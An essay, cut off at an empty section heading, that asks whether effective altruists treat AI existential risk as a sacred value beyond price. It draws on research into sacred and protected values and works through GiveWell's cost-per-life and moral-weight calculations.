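# Cost-effectiveness in effective altruism and the question of whether AI risk became a sacred cause

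## Effective altruism, existential risk and the two hypotheses

Effective altruism is a movement and research programme whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most with given resources. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) divided it into an intellectual project, working out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and a practical project, acting on the findings. "Good" means, as a first approximation, wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. MacAskill left out any duty to give, partly so that people with many moral views could take part. In a 2015 survey, 80 per cent of the movement's leaders had opposed including a required sacrifice in the definition. The definition also names no causes, so a focus on malaria or AI is only someone's current view of how to do the most good.

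Critics usually mean something more specific. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Gabriel distinguished a thin version of effective altruism, which holds that people should do the most good they can, from a thick version. The thick version adds that value lies largely in welfare, that people should maximize total welfare, and that tools such as cost-effectiveness analysis and randomized trials can measure it. Gabriel acknowledged that not every member holds all these views, but they explain many of the movement's judgments.

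### From charity evaluation to AI

The movement grew out of comparisons between charities for the poor. In 2007 two hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the few it judges to do the most good per dollar. Two years later MacAskill and another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a math problem. Seventeen people involved in setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, chose the movement's name on 3 December 2011.

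Gabriel describes how early effective altruists chose causes. They asked how large a problem was, whether it had a proven remedy, and whether other donors were neglecting it. Evaluators such as GiveWell then audited individual charities working on the chosen problems. This process led to three causes that still dominate the movement: global health, animal welfare and existential risk, which covers human extinction and comparable disasters. According to MacAskill, in 2016 alone the movement protected 6.5 million children from malaria with bednets, spared 360 million hens from cages, and helped to make AI safety a mainstream topic in machine learning research.

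AI has since become a leading priority in effective altruism. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Julie Pedersen and David Moss, 2025) analysed about 1,850 responses from people in the movement. Global health had a clear lead in the first survey, in 2015, but AI risk had caught up by 2024, when 35 per cent of respondents called it a top priority, compared with 30 per cent for global health and 21 per cent for animal welfare. Within existential risk, AI's lead is much larger. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on global catastrophic risks, put 86 per cent of its 2025 money into AI and 7 per cent into biological threats.

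Funding has shifted less than opinion. *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of public records, traced about 63 per cent of $2.6 billion in grants since 2012 to global health. Lucas Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated that the movement's organizations moved about $2 billion in 2025. Roughly half went to global health, 30 per cent to reducing global catastrophic risks (up from 20 per cent the year before) and 10 per cent to animal welfare. These figures are rough and omit several funders that did not report, including one devoted to AI safety. They also combine two funders with very different priorities. GiveWell sent all of its $490 million to global health, whereas Coefficient Giving, the largest funder and until recently called Open Philanthropy, put about half of its roughly $1 billion into catastrophic risks and 35 per cent into global health.

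### Cost-effectiveness and expected value

Cost-effectiveness is the amount of good done per unit of money or effort. A programme that averts ten deaths for $50,000 is twice as cost-effective as one that averts five deaths for the same sum. For a donor, the relevant figure is the effect of the next dollar, which may be smaller than the average effect of the dollars already spent.

It is easy to compare deaths with deaths, but harder to compare a child's life with a rise in a family's income. The forum post *What do you view as core EA principles* counts making the second kind of comparison among the movement's basic commitments. It notes that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy state outright how many doublings of a family's income equal one young child's life saved. Without some such figure, a funder could rank malaria charities against each other but not against cash grants.

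Many people dislike this sort of reasoning, and Gabriel devised a case that shows why. A donor can fund a campaign that would make a poor country's dangerous factories safer but would also leave it with fewer factory jobs. Gabriel predicted, without asking any effective altruists, that most of them would refuse even if they had no better use for the money, reasoning that the jobs help the poor more than the accidents hurt them. Someone who believes in a right to safe work would consider that trade-off impermissible. The movement also limits the acts it endorses. In *Effective altruism*, MacAskill and Pummer define the project as doing the most good without violating "side-constraints", which are moral limits on the means a person may use.

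Most efforts to do good may fail, so effective altruists also need a way to compare gambles. They use expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* contains a small example. One project will save 5 lives for certain. Another has a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 lives and will otherwise save nobody. The expected value of the first is 5 lives, and that of the second is

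0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 0 = 10 lives.

A donor guided by expected value picks the second, although it will fail nine times in ten. The Centre is less confident of this principle than of its core ones, which include recognizing trade-offs and caring about the number of lives at stake. It also concedes that the rule is hard to apply when nobody supplies the probabilities. Nobody supplies them for AI, but the rule is still the reason a speculative cause can compete with bednets, since a small chance of preventing an enormous loss can be worth more than a certain but modest gain.

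### Existential risk and longtermism

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone is not an adequate definition. Humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. Even the premature end of *Homo sapiens* need not be one if equally intelligent and sentient successors take its place. And some disasters would be about as bad while leaving people alive, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never returns, or a permanent worldwide tyranny that keeps most future people in misery. Greaves therefore uses premature extinction as a benchmark and counts an event as existential if it comes close to being that bad, even if humanity survives. She favours measuring the badness by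 the loss of expected value. On that approach, an existential catastrophe is an extreme loss on the same scale as other losses, and the concept itself does not rule out comparing them.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how much weight we give the future. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Longtermists who add up the welfare of everyone who might ever live can find the stakes so large that even a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than almost anything else a donor could fund.

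Effective altruists disagree about whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. When Pedersen and Moss surveyed them on this question, the average answer was neutral, but respondents split into one camp that agreed and another that disagreed. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave about 37 per cent to present-day human causes, 35 per cent to longtermist causes (a category that included global catastrophic risks) and 24 per cent to present-day animal causes. The most engaged members gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7 per cent among the less engaged. A few respondents assigned everything to a single category.

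Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within ten years has enough reason to fear it for the sake of people already alive, whether or not they are a longtermist. In the survey, though, respondents who agreed with the longtermist statement tended to rate AI risks higher.

### The puzzle and the two hypotheses

In the autumn of 2026, as warnings about AI multiplied, the Trump administration and much of the conservative press attacked effective altruists. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a White House memo accused them of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and the *New York Post* called the movement a "wacky cult". The first charge is that effective altruists weigh things no decent person would weigh, while the second suggests that they are believers who no longer weigh anything. It is hard to see how both could be true of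 the same people on the same subject.

There is a real puzzle behind those insults. People who believe they are averting the end of the world have a strong motive to treat that cause as beyond price. Psychologists use the term "sacred value" for something a community refuses to compare with or trade for ordinary goods, and human survival looks like an excellent candidate. Yet many of the people most worried about AI belong to a movement founded on the habit of pricing everything, including children's lives. Either that habit keeps them from treating AI risk as sacred, or they have made an exception for it.

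The protection hypothesis is that the habit of putting prices on outcomes keeps concern about AI risk open to comparison and revision. If so, effective altruists should be able to state what a given reduction in existential risk is worth in dollars, and the price above which they would buy bednets instead. They should accept some risk of catastrophe for a large enough benefit, and should cut spending on AI when their own estimates no longer favor it. It would count against the hypothesis if the main funders declined to name any price, or if members responded to a proposed trade with outrage and didn't consider the numbers.

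The exemption hypothesis holds that effective altruists kept estimating the cost-effectiveness of bednets and campaigns against hen cages, but came to treat existential risk as the one cause that no amount of other good can outweigh. Evidence against this would be that donors act on published estimates of what it costs to reduce existential risk, or that effective altruists are willing, on reflection, to accept some risk of extinction for the benefits AI might bring.

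The size of a donor's AI budget would not show whether AI risk had become a sacred cause, because a donor who compared every cause honestly might still give everything to AI safety, and one who held the cause sacred might have little to give. Refusing to lie or steal for AI safety would not show it either, since that refusal limits only the means a person will use and leaves open how they rank AI safety against other causes.

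MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) contains material for both hypotheses. MacAskill now works mainly on the consequences of advanced AI, but he treats this as a focus for the next five years, to be reassessed afterwards. He also wants people and money spread over more causes than at present. Both positions are what one would expect if AI risk were a revisable priority. But he grants that reducing the risk of an AI takeover may seem essentially all that matters to a reader who thinks a takeover very likely. He also reports that very few people in the movement still work on comparing causes, because most are busy with the problems they have already chosen. Moore found something similar among charity evaluators. Of those that focus on impact, only Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, covers AI risk, although several grantmakers fund work on it. However,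 people can stop comparing causes because they are busy, without anyone having forbidden it. Supporting the exemption hypothesis would require evidence that effective altruists resist the comparison when somebody offers it.

The protection hypothesis also includes a causal claim, which is harder to test. If effective altruists do discuss the price of extinction calmly, the habit of pricing may have made them calm, or the movement may attract people who were never troubled by such sums. Studying people who fear AI but never acquired that habit would help distinguish the two explanations.

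Many people who fear AI are not effective altruists. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of Americans concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and hardly any of them can be effective altruists. Some, such as Williams (2026) in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, reject the movement outright, considering it too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines. AI safety has also become a separate field with its own institutions, and MacAskill observes that its groups are often displacing those of effective altruism on university campuses. Conversely, many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone, as Olvera (2026) notes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*. Effective altruists'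 prices and budgets are therefore evidence about one movement, and whatever they show, people who came to fear AI by another route may hold human survival sacred.

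## What makes a value sacred

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods, trading it for them or mixing the two in any other way. Valuing human survival very highly would therefore not be enough to make it sacred. A sacred value need not be religious. For example, racial equality can be sacred to social democrats, and individual autonomy to radical libertarians. The definition concerns what a community professes, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that people's actual choices may not match.

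Three years earlier, Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, had described much the same phenomenon, using the title's term for values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They proposed that protected values come from rules about actions, such as "do not destroy forests", rather than from concern for outcomes. If so, several other traits should accompany the refusal to trade. People should be insensitive to quantity, so that, in an example from *What's bad is easy*, one abortion is as bad as a hundred. They should care about their own part in a wrong, and refuse to buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase would not affect any forest. They should also feel morally obliged, grow angry at the thought of a trade, and deny through wishful thinking that one is needed. In five studies, Baron and Spranca found that each of these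 traits was associated with resistance to trade-offs.

The two definitions mostly cover the same values, but Tetlock and colleagues describe values held by a community, which treats even comparing them with other values as an offence. Baron and Spranca's protected value belongs to an individual, who may be the only person to hold it and who reveals it by saying that no benefit could justify a certain act.

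If protected values are rules about acts, they are an awkward fit for a cause like human survival, which is an outcome. Someone could refuse ever to endanger humanity and still feel no duty to spend money protecting it. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values object especially strongly to harmful acts, compared with harmful omissions. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that in environmental scenarios these values more often took the form of a duty to act than of a prohibition. So it seems possible to hold a cause sacred in the sense of owing it effort and money.

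Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, distinguish two obstacles to comparing values. Some comparisons are difficult because people have neither experience nor a cultural standard to guide them. Others offend people because they seem to damage the thing compared. For example, a person who works out what a friendship is worth in money shows that he is not much of a friend. Fiske and Tetlock call this second obstacle constitutive incommensurability and sum it up in the phrase "to compare is to destroy".

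### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Whether a trade-off offends people depends on what is being exchanged. Paying someone to clean a house is a routine trade-off, since money and housework are both ordinary goods. Buying votes is a taboo trade-off, because it exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good. A surgeon with one donor liver and two dying children faces a tragic trade-off, because the choice is between two sacred values.

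Fiske and Tetlock explain the boundaries by the kind of relationship involved. People share some things as members of a community, owe others to an authority, divide others equally, and buy and sell the rest. A trade becomes taboo when someone brings prices into a relationship that follows one of the other principles. Vote-buying, for example, applies market rules to elections, where each person is supposed to have one vote. Cultures assign things to these categories differently, so a trade can be ordinary in one society and scandalous in another.

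Political subcultures also differ in which trades they find outrageous. Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified the consistent libertarians, conservatives, liberals and Marxists. These students judged five routine transactions, such as buying food or a house, and nine taboo ones, including the sale of organs, votes and adoption rights. On a seven-point index, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones. The Marxists objected even to some of the routine trades, while the libertarians hardly minded the taboo ones.

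There were only 12 libertarians, but they are the closest in this research to a community that will put a price on anything. Their written comments suggest that they also felt outrage, but reserved it for "moral busybodies" who want to restrict free exchange. People can therefore be relaxed about most prices and still fiercely protect one thing, which is the pattern that the exemption hypothesis attributes to effective altruists.

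### The hospital administrator

Tetlock and colleagues then gave 228 people one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who directs health care management at a major hospital. In the taboo versions, a five-year-old, Johnny, needs a liver transplant that will cost the hospital $1,000,000. Robert could spend that money instead on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic versions, the hospital has only one liver, and Robert must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy.

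The versions also differed in how Robert decided and what he chose. In half, he found the decision easy and made it quickly, and in the other half he found it very difficult and made it only after long thought. He saved Johnny in half the versions, and in the rest he chose the hospital's other needs or the other boy. Participants rated the decision on seven-point scales for qualities such as goodness, wisdom, morality and fairness, and reported their disgust. Tetlock and colleagues combined these answers into an index of outrage. The average outrage scores for the eight versions were as follows.

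| Trade-off | Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo | Spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic | Saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic | Saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Hardly anyone objected when Robert saved Johnny without hesitating, but outrage more than doubled when he deliberated for a long time first, even though he still saved the child. Participants were also more likely to want Robert dismissed or punished, or to end a friendship with him. In the tragic versions, long deliberation improved his reputation, whichever boy he saved. Tetlock and colleagues infer that people consider anyone who thinks that long about the dollar value of a child's life morally suspect, but see long thought about which of two children to save as showing respect for the gravity of the choice.

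The story always paired slowness with difficulty, so we can't tell from the results whether participants minded the time Robert took or his finding the choice hard. An effective altruist would probably raise a different objection. Better equipment and better doctors also save patients, and if the $1,000,000 would save two of them, Robert is choosing between one life and two. On that view the trade-off was always tragic, and it looked taboo only because the story left out the other patients. Much of the dispute about pricing lives is over whether such trade-offs are taboo or tragic. Robert looked bad for deliberating long and hard even when he chose well, and a charity evaluator deliberates in the same way, in public, when it spends months working out how much money a child's life is worth.

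### Moral cleansing, forbidden base rates and heretical counterfactuals

Tetlock and colleagues expected that even thinking about a taboo trade-off would make people feel tainted and try to reaffirm their values, a response they call moral cleansing. Participants who had read a taboo version of Robert's story were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who had read a tragic one (4.88 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale). If Robert had agonized over the money, their willingness was about equally high whether or not he saved Johnny. Among the political activists, mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing to campaign against the sale of adoption rights after working through the list of taboo trades than before. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, that a story about a child waiting for a liver may persuade people that livers are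 scarce. Participants also only stated an intention to help, which took no effort.

The same paper extends the idea of the sacred from trade-offs to beliefs. A forbidden base rate is a statistic that a good forecaster would use without hesitation but whose use offends a community. In one experiment, 199 students considered how an insurer should treat six towns. Fire or burglary damaged 10 per cent of houses a year in three of the towns and less than 1 per cent in the others. Racial liberals insisted much more strongly on equal prices when they learned that the risky towns were 85 per cent Black. They were no more likely than other students to dispute the figures, but they objected to the company using them, whether or not they were true.

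In a further experiment, students set a premium and then learned that the high-risk area was mostly Black. Of the 52 liberals, 27 lowered their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals who had used the risk statistic without knowing its link to race also showed more interest in joining a rally for racial equality. These responses need not be mistakes in reasoning, since the liberals gave up some accuracy in pricing to avoid adding to the burdens of a group that had long suffered discrimination.

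A heretical counterfactual is a "what if" about a movement's founding that believers find offensive because it makes the outcome look accidental. Tetlock and colleagues asked students to imagine, for instance, that Joseph had not believed the angel's message about Mary, so Jesus grew up without a father and developed a different personality. Christian fundamentalists resisted these counterfactuals most strongly, scoring 7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 for moderates. They were also the most offended by anyone who endorsed them. They had no special objection to the same reasoning about ordinary people, such as the claim that a child whose father leaves will probably turn out differently.

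These findings are relevant to existential risk because the argument for working on it depends on probabilities and causal explanations. A community could protect such a cause by refusing to put a price on it, or by treating a low estimate of the danger as an insult.

### How firmly people hold sacred values

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people who declare something beyond price respond to taboo trade-offs with outrage, but often go along with them once someone redescribes them as routine or tragic. Tetlock and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which people softened their opposition to organ sales if convinced that the sales would save patients who would otherwise die, that the poor would get help to buy organs, and that nobody would have to sell one out of desperation. The trade then has lives on both sides and no longer looks like an exchange of the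 human body for money.

The way leaders talk about an issue can also contribute to sacralization, the process by which a cause becomes sacred. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, the psychologist Steven Sloman describes a study by Morgan Marietta, who showed students either absolutist rhetoric or rhetoric about consequences on issues such as gun ownership and the death penalty. The absolutist rhetoric did not change their opinions, but it made them more likely to say the issue was too important for normal democratic politics. Sloman also reports that Iran's leaders ran a campaign to persuade the population that possessing nuclear weapons should be a sacred value.

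Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested more systematically whether people hold such values as absolutely as they say. They asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as felling an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57 per cent of cases the students answered that no benefit could justify the act. When the interviewer asked them to look for exceptions, they found one in about half of these cases, but changed only about a tenth of their absolute answers. The effect was larger in a later online experiment, where the share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent on items for which people had to think of a counterexample and hardly changed on the others.

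In two thirds of cases where two protected values conflicted, participants did not think it immoral to sacrifice either value for the other. But they were about twice as likely to claim that such choices can always be avoided as they were when two ordinary values conflicted (23 per cent against 12), which is the wishful denial Baron and Spranca had described.

People were also more willing to compromise when harm was unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, which might cause harms ranging from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. Some said they would accept it only if it did no harm, or not even then. Yet in those same cases, when the benefit was certain, they approved the wheat 43 per cent of the time if the chance of harm was one in ten million and 7.5 per cent of the time if it was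 one in ten. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They also allow that people may treat a very small probability as zero, in which case someone who approves the wheat has not agreed to a trade.

Other evidence suggests that some people do not compromise on such values. Tanner and Medin found that describing outcomes differently had no effect on people with strong protected values, although it readily swayed people with few. In the field, trying to buy people off can make matters worse.

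Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed compromise on the issues in question, but only some were absolutists, who would reject any trade, however much it benefited their people. Among settlers, 46 per cent were absolutists about giving up land.

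Each participant reacted to one of three hypothetical peace deals. In one experiment, the basic deal required Palestinians to recognize the sacred and historic right of the Jewish people to Israel in return for a state in nearly all of the West Bank and Gaza. A second version added $1 billion a year from Israel for ten years. In a third, instead of paying money, Israel would recognize the Palestinians' right to a state and apologize for the wrongs done to them.

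The money made participants who had only a strong preference less hostile to the deal, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among Palestinian students and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters, even though participants did not become more confident that the peace would work. Material offers also backfired in a 2010 study described in a University of Michigan report, *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows*. Iranians who held their country's nuclear programme sacred opposed giving it up more violently when the deal included economic aid or relief from sanctions.

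Ginges and colleagues present their results as a reply to researchers who had called sacred values "pseudosacred" because people compromised on them so easily in the laboratory. Both sets of findings can be right, because the stakes and the source of the pressure differed. Few American students have much at stake in an old-growth forest, whereas the settlers might have had to leave their homes. Baron and Leshner invited people to find their own exceptions, while the settlers and refugees were reacting to payments from an adversary or a foreign power. Effective altruists arguing with one another about AI are closer to the first situation, so they might compromise more readily than they would if an AI company offered them money to drop the subject.

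### Sacred values and their look-alikes

People can refuse a trade for several reasons other than holding a value sacred. A strong preference is the easiest of these to distinguish from a sacred value, because a better offer weakens the resistance, as it did among the settlers and students who were not absolutists.

A very large finite value is much harder to distinguish from a sacred one. Suppose that an action brings a benefit worth *B* but carries a probability *p* of a loss worth *V*. Someone guided by expected value accepts it when

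*p* × *V* < *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / *V*.

If the loss is worth $1 trillion and the benefit $1 million, the action is acceptable whenever the probability of the loss is below one in a million. Placing a higher finite value on the loss lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. If the value is infinite, no probability above zero is low enough. Nearly all the trades that come up in practice might lie above the threshold, so a person with an enormous but finite value would refuse them and look exactly like someone with a sacred value. Telling the two apart requires asking about extreme cases. Baron and Leshner mention that people who claim they would never trade life for money are commonly asked whether they would really refuse to cross a street, at some risk of being killed by a car, to collect $1,000 they had just won.

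People also keep rules because of their good effects. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (2003), Baron notes that someone who judges everything by its consequences may still do best to follow a simple rule such as "Don't kill noncombatants", even when breaking it appears to be for the best, because people are bad at recognizing the true exceptions. When Baron and Leshner offered this justification as a survey answer, participants chose it in only 9 per cent of cases. In 38 per cent, they answered that they could not imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable. People who keep a rule for its effects can explain what it is for, and should give it up if they learn that it does more harm than good.

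Finally, some things are hard to measure. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* draws on work by Beattie to distinguish people who are unable to make a trade-off from those who are unwilling. People may say they cannot weigh a higher chance of cancer against a lower chance of osteoporosis, yet Beattie found that their judgments on such matters are often consistent. Someone may similarly decline to price a reduction in existential risk because nobody knows how much risk a given grant removes. That person should welcome a better estimate, whereas someone who holds the cause sacred would object to using even an accurate one.

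### Four tests

One way to find out whether a community treats a cause as sacred is to see if its members would give it up for a large enough benefit of another kind. Sloman considers willingness to give up a position for material benefit a key test. When Baron and Leshner's participants thought of exceptions, they more often gave up lives to save lives, or species to save species, than accepted a different kind of benefit. Such exchanges are tragic trade-offs at most, and people who hold life sacred can make them. An effective altruist who weighs AI safety against malaria nets is comparing lives with lives, so this is weaker evidence of openness than a willingness to trade AI safety for money, comfort or economic growth.

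People who state a price may also not act on it, or may set it so high that no real offer could meet it. Refusing to name a price does not prove that a value is sacred either, because the person may find the value hard to measure or may be bargaining. Economists face the same uncertainty when survey respondents refuse to price a life.

Another approach is to vary the quantities and see whether people's judgments change. Baron and Spranca's account implies that judgments about a protected value should barely change. But Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, found that the result depends on how the question is asked. In one scenario, they told 74 undergraduates that opening a dam would save 20 species of fish but wipe out some species downstream. Half of the students stated the largest loss at which they would open the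 dam. In this group, those with protected values accepted smaller losses, and so looked less sensitive to quantity than the others. The remaining students answered yes or no to a series of possible losses (2 species, then 6, and so on up to 18), and those with protected values looked more sensitive. Bartels and Medin suggest that the series of questions implies that some trade is appropriate and draws attention to the net benefit.

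This test is also hard to apply to existential risk. Someone who held human survival sacred and wanted to make it as likely as possible would care a great deal whether risk fell by 0.01 per cent or 0.02 per cent. Sensitivity to how much of the sacred good is at stake is therefore poor evidence against sacredness. A more revealing test is to increase the ordinary good offered in exchange and see whether the person's answer ever changes. Even if it never does, the person may still place a very large but finite value on survival.

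The experiments on base rates and counterfactuals suggest looking at how people react to probabilities that weaken the case for their cause. Baron describes a tendency he calls belief overkill, in which people with moralistic goals also believe that the consequences favour those goals. In a community with a sacred cause, one would expect members to distrust low estimates of the danger, and the people who offer them to lose standing.

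Yet people can welcome an estimate without using it. The liberals in the insurance experiment did not dispute the statistics but still refused to let them affect the price. One would have to check whether a lower probability changes what people fund. An unchanged budget might still be reasonable, since a cause with large enough stakes can remain the best choice after its probability has halved. People may also reject a low estimate because the argument for it is bad.

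The last sign of a sacred value is that people respond to a proposed trade with outrage rather than argument. Tetlock and colleagues found that outrage was the main response to taboo trade-offs, and Ginges and colleagues found that absolutists became more outraged when the researchers added incentives to the deal. But people also get angry about things that are not sacred, such as when they suspect that whoever proposed the trade will profit from it. Some may also exaggerate their anger to impress their own side.

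A calm response doesn't settle whether a value is sacred, either. Tetlock and colleagues noticed that many of their participants quickly dismissed an offensive idea and considered the matter closed, which takes no visible anger. Members of a movement that prizes civil debate may learn to answer any proposal with reasons, even one they would never accept. The content of those reasons therefore matters, particularly whether anyone says how large the benefit would have to be for them to accept the trade.

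## How effective altruists put a price on a life

GiveWell (2025) now values saving a five-year-old's life as much as doubling the consumption of 134 very poor people for a year. The 134 is a moral weight, a measure of how much one outcome counts relative to another. GiveWell argues that funders cannot avoid such judgments, because anyone who gives to a malaria charity instead of one that hands out cash has at least implicitly ranked the two outcomes.

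### From dollars to deaths averted

In June 2025 GiveWell recommended a $10.4 million grant to Malaria Consortium, a charity that gives young children in Chad antimalarial medicine during the months when the disease spreads most (seasonal malaria chemoprevention, or SMC). GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)* (2025) includes a simplified version of the calculation behind the grant. It starts with the cost of reaching one child, about $8, so the grant covers about 1.3 million children. GiveWell assumes that none of them would have received the medicine otherwise.

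To get from children reached to deaths averted, GiveWell multiplies three estimates. Without the medicine, 0.48 per cent of the children would die in a year from malaria and associated causes. About 70 per cent of those deaths would fall in the treatment season, and the medicine prevents 79 per cent of them. The chance that treating a child averts a death is therefore

0.0048 × 0.70 × 0.79 ≈ 0.00265,

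or about 1 in 380, and the cost per death averted is

$8 ÷ 0.00265 ≈ $3,000.

The death rate is the least certain of these figures. GiveWell relies on two international models of child mortality, neither of which seems to use direct data on causes of death in Chad. One model's estimate of malaria deaths is more than double the other's, and GiveWell gives them equal weight. Its plausible range for the death rate is 0.1 to 0.8 per cent, which by itself could make the programme anywhere from 5 to 28 times as good as cash.

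### Malaria medicine against cash

So far, the only moral judgment in the calculation is the decision to count deaths. GiveWell applies moral weights when it converts deaths into units of value, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Averting a newborn's death counts for 84 units. The figure peaks at 134 for children aged five to nine, then falls to 86 at age forty and 12 after eighty. The average is 116 for the ages at which young children die of malaria.

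Illness goes on the same scale, at 2.3 units for each year of healthy life lost. In GiveWell's example, clubfoot in both feet takes away 23.7 per cent of full health for 50 years, so curing it is worth

0.237 × 50 × 2.3 ≈ 27 units.

A young child's death from malaria therefore counts for a little more than four cases of clubfoot.

GiveWell then compares every programme with the good done by giving cash to people in extreme poverty. GiveWell (2026) puts this benchmark at about 0.003 units per dollar, so doubling one person's consumption for a year costs roughly $330. Giving out $3,000 in cash would produce about 9 units, while spending it on malaria medicine in Chad averts one death, worth 116 units. These rounded figures make the medicine about 13 times as good as the benchmark. GiveWell's own figure at this stage is 11, and rounding probably explains the difference.

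Young children's deaths make up only 79 per cent of the benefits in the model. Another 4 per cent comes from averting deaths among older people and 17 per cent from the higher incomes that children who avoid malaria earn later. Including these benefits raises the figure from 11 to about 14. GiveWell then adds 34 per cent for effects outside the main model and subtracts 8 per cent for concerns about the charity. It takes off a further 1 and 7 per cent for the ways its grant might change what other funders do:

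14 × 1.34 × 0.92 × 0.99 × 0.93 ≈ 16.

The grant is therefore about 16 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. Since May 2026 GiveWell has funded programmes that score at least 6.

These figures imply two very different prices for a life. At $330 per unit, GiveWell values averting a young child's death from malaria as much as giving about $38,000 to the poor. But it will not pay that much, because the same money could save several children elsewhere. With a bar of 6, it would pay at most about $6,400, counting only the benefit of the death averted. Earlier in 2026 the bar was 8, which implied a maximum of about $4,800. GiveWell (2026) lowered the bar because it expected to have more money to give; its view of what a life is worth had not changed.

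In practice, GiveWell pays even less. Its *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns* estimates that insecticide-treated bednets in Nigeria save a life for about $4,300. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes GiveWell's largest grant so far, which should avert about 67,000 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at about $4,100 each.

The benchmark also understates what a good cash charity achieves, because it counts only the recipients' extra consumption. GiveWell used to base it on the main programme of GiveDirectly, which gives money to poor households without conditions, but now rates that programme at three to four times the benchmark. GiveDirectly (2024) attributes the higher rating to new estimates of how cash affects local economies, consumption and child mortality. Time (2026) reported on a later working paper, which found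 that mortality among children under five fell by 45 per cent in Kenyan households that received the transfers. The medicine in Chad, at 16 times the benchmark, looks only four or five times as good as GiveDirectly's programme. If cash also saves children, the choice between saving lives and giving money is partly a choice about which lives to save.

GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. When two programmes score about the same, it relies heavily on other considerations, such as a charity's track record.

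### Where the moral weights came from

In 2008 GiveWell preferred to leave the major value judgments to its donors. By 2017 it was asking its staff for moral weights. Some staff considered life expectancy, the grief that follows deaths at different ages, or how a child gradually develops into a person. Others looked at what governments pay to prevent deaths, or consulted philosophers. GiveWell used the median result, which by August 2019 assigned 48 units to a young child's death and 85 to an older person's.

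GiveWell saw problems with this method. Its staff knew little about the lives of the people its grants affected, and the weights could swing when employees came or went. It had also asked a few donors, but they hesitated to answer and preferred to defer to GiveWell.

Donors eventually helped set the relative value of preventing deaths at different ages. In 2020 GiveWell surveyed about 70 of its largest donors and gave their answers 60 per cent of the weight. Another 30 per cent went to a standard measure of the years of life lost at each age, and 10 per cent to the weights of one staff member whose views were near the median. GiveWell did not ask these donors to compare lives with money. For that comparison it used a survey of people in Ghana and Kenya, along with other arguments for giving health more weight.

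GiveWell is not satisfied with the result, which it describes as a set of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale. In a post about its plans to fund more programmes that raise incomes, GiveWell (2025) called the weights "a necessary tool, not an absolute truth" and noted that some donors, staff and recipients value income more highly than it does. According to its *Our approach to moral weights*, Founders Pledge also mixes sources, giving equal weight to the figures of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the views of people in extreme poverty, and a utilitarian calculation of the happiness in a life.

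### What people in Ghana and Kenya answered

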